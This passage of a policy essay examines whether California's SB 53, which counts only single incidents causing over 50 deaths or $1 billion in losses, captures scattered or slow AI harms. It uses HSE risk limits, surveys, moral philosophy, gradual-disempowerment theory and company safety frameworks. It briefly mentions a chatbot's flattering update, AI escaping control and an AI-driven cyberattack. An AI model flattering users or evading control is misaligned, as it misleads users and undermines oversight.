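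HSE based the limit on a political judgment about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the risk from the industrial sites, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warned that the limit might not suit very different dangers, such as dam failures or crowd crushes.

HSE treats clustered deaths differently mainly because they can destroy public confidence in the institutions meant to protect people, even if the protections were very good. Its guidance for sites with major hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, says decisions about costly safety measures must reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE calls these worries "societal concerns", although its *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes the concept as "somewhat elusive and nebulous".

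Clustered deaths can also do harm that a death toll doesn't measure. In 1966 a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 116 children and 28 adults. If those 144 people had died in 144 different towns, it would have been just as terrible for their families, but no town would have lost so many of its children in one morning.

Sometimes, though, clustering reduces grief. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective, but not which one. Each person's risk is the same whether they fly together or separately. If they fly together, they either all survive or all die, leaving no one in the family to mourn. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

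HSE also suggests that nobody should impose a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year on any individual member of the public. The model whose medical advice raises each user's risk by one in 10,000 is exactly at that limit, no matter how many users it has or how many incidents there are. The hypothetical 1% rise in suicides adds 1.4 deaths per million users, slightly above the one-in-a-million level, so HSE would expect the company to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

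HSE can act even on a risk below that level. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning was about one in 1.5 million, or roughly 38 deaths a year in Britain. HSE still took strict action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in danger.

These limits are guidelines for industrial hazards, and a regulator couldn't simply apply them to chatbots. But a regulator can take clustered deaths especially seriously and still have a rule for scattered ones, while SB 53 has a rule only for clustered deaths.

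### Do people think clustered deaths are worse?

A simpler reason for a regulator to give clustered deaths extra weight might be that the public wants it to. Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define a catastrophe as a "bunching of fatalities" and compare risks with the same expected number of deaths, using an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem will certainly kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, but someone averse to catastrophes would, like Sunstein, most want to prevent the third.

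Some risk analysts express this preference by counting an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^α. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is 1.2, one accident that kills 50 people counts as much as about 109 separate deaths. SB 53 is more extreme than any formula of this kind, because it gives 51 separate deaths no weight.

Most surveys have not found catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. In 13 of them, people preferred the option in which deaths were more clustered. In three they preferred the opposite, and three were mixed. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested lay people and hazard experts on choices involving up to 100 deaths, and neither group was averse to the larger accidents.

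One exception is *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Hammerton and colleagues. They asked whether it is better to lose exactly one unidentified person out of a group of *N* or to give each member an independent 1/*N* chance of dying. The expected loss is one life either way, but the independent risks could kill several people. A majority preferred the certain loss of one.

The wording of a question can reverse the answer most people give. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program had a certain result, and the other might save everyone or no one. 72% chose the certain result when the programs were described by lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same programs were described by deaths.

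British transport officials have taken the surveys seriously. In a study for London Underground, 67% of people disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. A 1998 survey found that 20% of people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. The next year a train crash near Paddington station in London killed 31 people, but when researchers repeated the survey with a new group, the share had risen only to 23%. In 2003 Britain's rail safety board stopped giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents.

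The questions were hypothetical, however, and people who choose a gamble may just be hoping that nobody dies. People's answers may also differ from their behavior. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying because they feared another disaster. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra deaths over the next year, scattered across many road crashes.

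In 1984 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based only on the number of deaths adequately models an accident's societal impact, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. Engineers may learn nothing new from a bus crash that kills 50 people, while a minor fault at a nuclear plant may reveal a flaw in every reactor of the same design.

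This is a good argument for paying special attention to AI that escapes control, but a poor one for the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, but it revealed a lot about what AI agents might do. A small rise in deaths among a model's users would also be a warning, if anyone detected it.

### Many small harms against one large one

Philosophers have argued for decades about when harms to different people add up. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

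Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This is a reply to a developer who says its share of a harm is too small to matter. If ten chatbots each leave a lonely user a little more isolated, the user may become severely depressed although no single chatbot made a noticeable difference. But each of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain, so we can't use the example to judge a harm that remains small for everyone.

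In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon considers whether small harms to many people can outweigh a serious harm to one. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Scanlon says the station should rescue Jones now, however many millions of people are watching. He compares people's objections one at a time, and no viewer's objection to missing part of a match is as strong as Jones's objection to being left there.

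Alastair Norcross disagrees, arguing in "Comparing Harms" (1997) that enough mild headaches can be worse than a death. One death is presumably less bad than a huge number of slightly lesser injuries. Those are less bad than an even larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, enough headaches must be worse than one death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that the comparison carries over.

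Norcross also points out that lower speed limits would save lives, yet we accept the extra deaths so that millions of people can arrive a little sooner. Scanlon's supporters can reply that drivers share both the benefit and the risk, so a faster road may be worth the risk for each of them, while Jones gets nothing from the football match.

Other philosophers look for a middle position, limited aggregation, in which only harms that are serious enough add up. Frances Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1993) considers a rescuer who can save only one of two strangers. Kamm argues that the choice shouldn't depend on whether saving one of them would also cure somebody else's sore throat, though also saving somebody's leg might matter.

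Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). A person's claim to be helped counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and the rescuer adds up the claims that count. To decide whether a claim is strong enough, Voorhoeve asks whether the person could reasonably put themselves first. For example, someone may save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

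The rule fits many people's intuitions, but it implies, oddly, that which of two options is better can depend on whether a third is available. Voorhoeve accepts this to avoid Norcross's conclusion.

### Scattered deaths and scattered dollars

The philosophers' disagreement matters less for scattered deaths. Someone who dies because of bad medical advice loses as much as someone who dies in an explosion. Scanlon accepts that when harms are equally serious, it can be worse for more people to suffer them, so Scanlon and Norcross could both say that 50 separate deaths are worse than one. A few philosophers, most famously John Taurek, deny that numbers matter even when the harms are equally serious. For most people, though, the hard part is proving that the deaths happened.

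Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to judge a policy by the risks people face beforehand or by the deaths that result. The difference matters here because each user faces only a one-in-10,000 risk beforehand, and the objection to a small risk is much weaker than the objection to certain death. Judging by the deaths seems better in this case, because with a million users it is almost certain that some will die, and not knowing their names in advance doesn't make their deaths less serious.

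Scattered financial losses have the opposite problem. Bank records can prove that a million people lost $1,500 each, but people disagree about how bad that is. Norcross would add the losses together. Scanlon would say that no number of minor losses could match one death.

For Voorhoeve, much would depend on how badly losing $1,500 would affect each victim. A retired person with $2,000 in savings might have to go without medicine, while a wealthy investor might hardly notice. The total is $1.5 billion whether the victims are rich or poor, so we can't tell from it how many were seriously harmed.

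Philosophers who refuse to add up small losses have no reason to oppose preventing those losses when nothing more serious is at stake. California could ask developers to estimate how much fraud a model would make possible without leaving anyone to suffer a more serious harm. The conflict would return only if a company's safety staff had to choose between reducing the risk of fraud and reducing the risk from biological weapons.

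SB 53's single-incident requirement may have practical advantages, but it doesn't match any of these theories about when harms add up. If a model took $1 from each of 1.1 billion bank accounts in one night, the law would add together losses that Scanlon would consider trivial. If it ruined thousands of families in each of two separate attacks, the law wouldn't combine the losses from the two attacks, even though Scanlon, Norcross and Voorhoeve would all take them seriously.

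### Slow catastrophes

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could destroy civilization without a single decisive event. In this "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions worsen one another and gradually make society less resilient, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made it hard to trust the news, and criminals can take over household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, disinformation hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

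SB 53 might cover the cyberattack if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight, but it wouldn't cover most of the damage that had made society fragile. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators that would each monitor part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A central body would also oversee the most advanced AI.

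One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread, but weaker evidence that the world can't recover from them. The same connections helped vaccines and money reach people, and most economies grew again within a year or two.

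Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity makes the theory more realistic and helps regulators decide what to monitor. But regulators also have to know how much disruption is too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves those critical thresholds to later research.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a catastrophe could happen slowly, without a final shock, as AI takes over more of the work and people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to care what voters wanted, and voters would find it harder to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could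 result from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without any hostile AI.

Even a law that counted all deaths and property losses over twelve months could miss this process, because it can happen without either. A company that replaces its accountants with AI may offer its customers better service at a lower price, and a voter who gets political advice from a chatbot may be happy with it. A government worried about disempowerment would have to measure how much influence people still have, which is much harder to define than a death or a property loss.

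In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories treat people as too passive. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as when people who feel threatened by a technology organize, protest and demand new laws.

The response to chatbots so far gives Jedlička some support. Families and nine states have sued OpenAI, California has passed a law on companion chatbots, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. But people were reacting to harm they could see, such as a teenager's death or a chatbot's strange replies, and they can't resist harm they never notice.

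Jedlička still thinks a crisis is possible. If people expect AI to take over, their reaction could cause one, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The crisis could come suddenly, even if the technology changed slowly.

Another possible objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that well-behaved AI could warn people that they were losing influence and help them regain it. That might work if people were free to follow the advice, but a company that kept its human managers could lose business to one that didn't, and a country that slowed down could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how likely permanent disempowerment is or how soon legislators would have to act.

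### What AI companies count as severe harm

OpenAI has two safety frameworks with very different thresholds. It uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and that framework's definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy. It addresses "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

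Anthropic gave similar figures in its original 2023 safety policy, but only for devastation that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. Those conditions would exclude most diffuse harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a number.

| Framework | People harmed | Financial harm | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
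| OpenAI, for legal compliance | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | Yes, for these figures |
| OpenAI, own policy (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions in damage, as an example | No, but the model must directly cause it |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No number | No number | No |

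OpenAI's own policy has a much higher threshold than SB 53, but in some ways it covers diffuse harm more readily. It doesn't require a single incident, so a model that slowly caused thousands of deaths could reach the threshold. "Economic damage" in the policy could also include lost wages, which probably aren't property under SB 53.

Size alone isn't enough, however. OpenAI tracks a danger under this policy only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Slow-growing fraud would fail the last test if banks can refund the victims. Suicides are irreversible, but a small rise in their number might not be measurable.

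OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a diffuse risk can end up in a gap between company and government oversight. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and graded it from low to critical. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

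OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as "a higher-level societal and regulatory issue". But five months later, California passed SB 53, whose list of conduct doesn't include persuasion.

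Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's compliance framework as "harmful manipulation", the term used in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's definition covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or weaken democracy. These are close to the slow political harms that worry Kasirzadeh and Kulveit.

The framework describes three levels of increasingly dangerous abilities for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That is partly reasonable, because a test can measure how persuasive a model is in one conversation but not what thousands of fake accounts will do during an election. But OpenAI hasn't said how much manipulation it would have to find before it withdrew a model.
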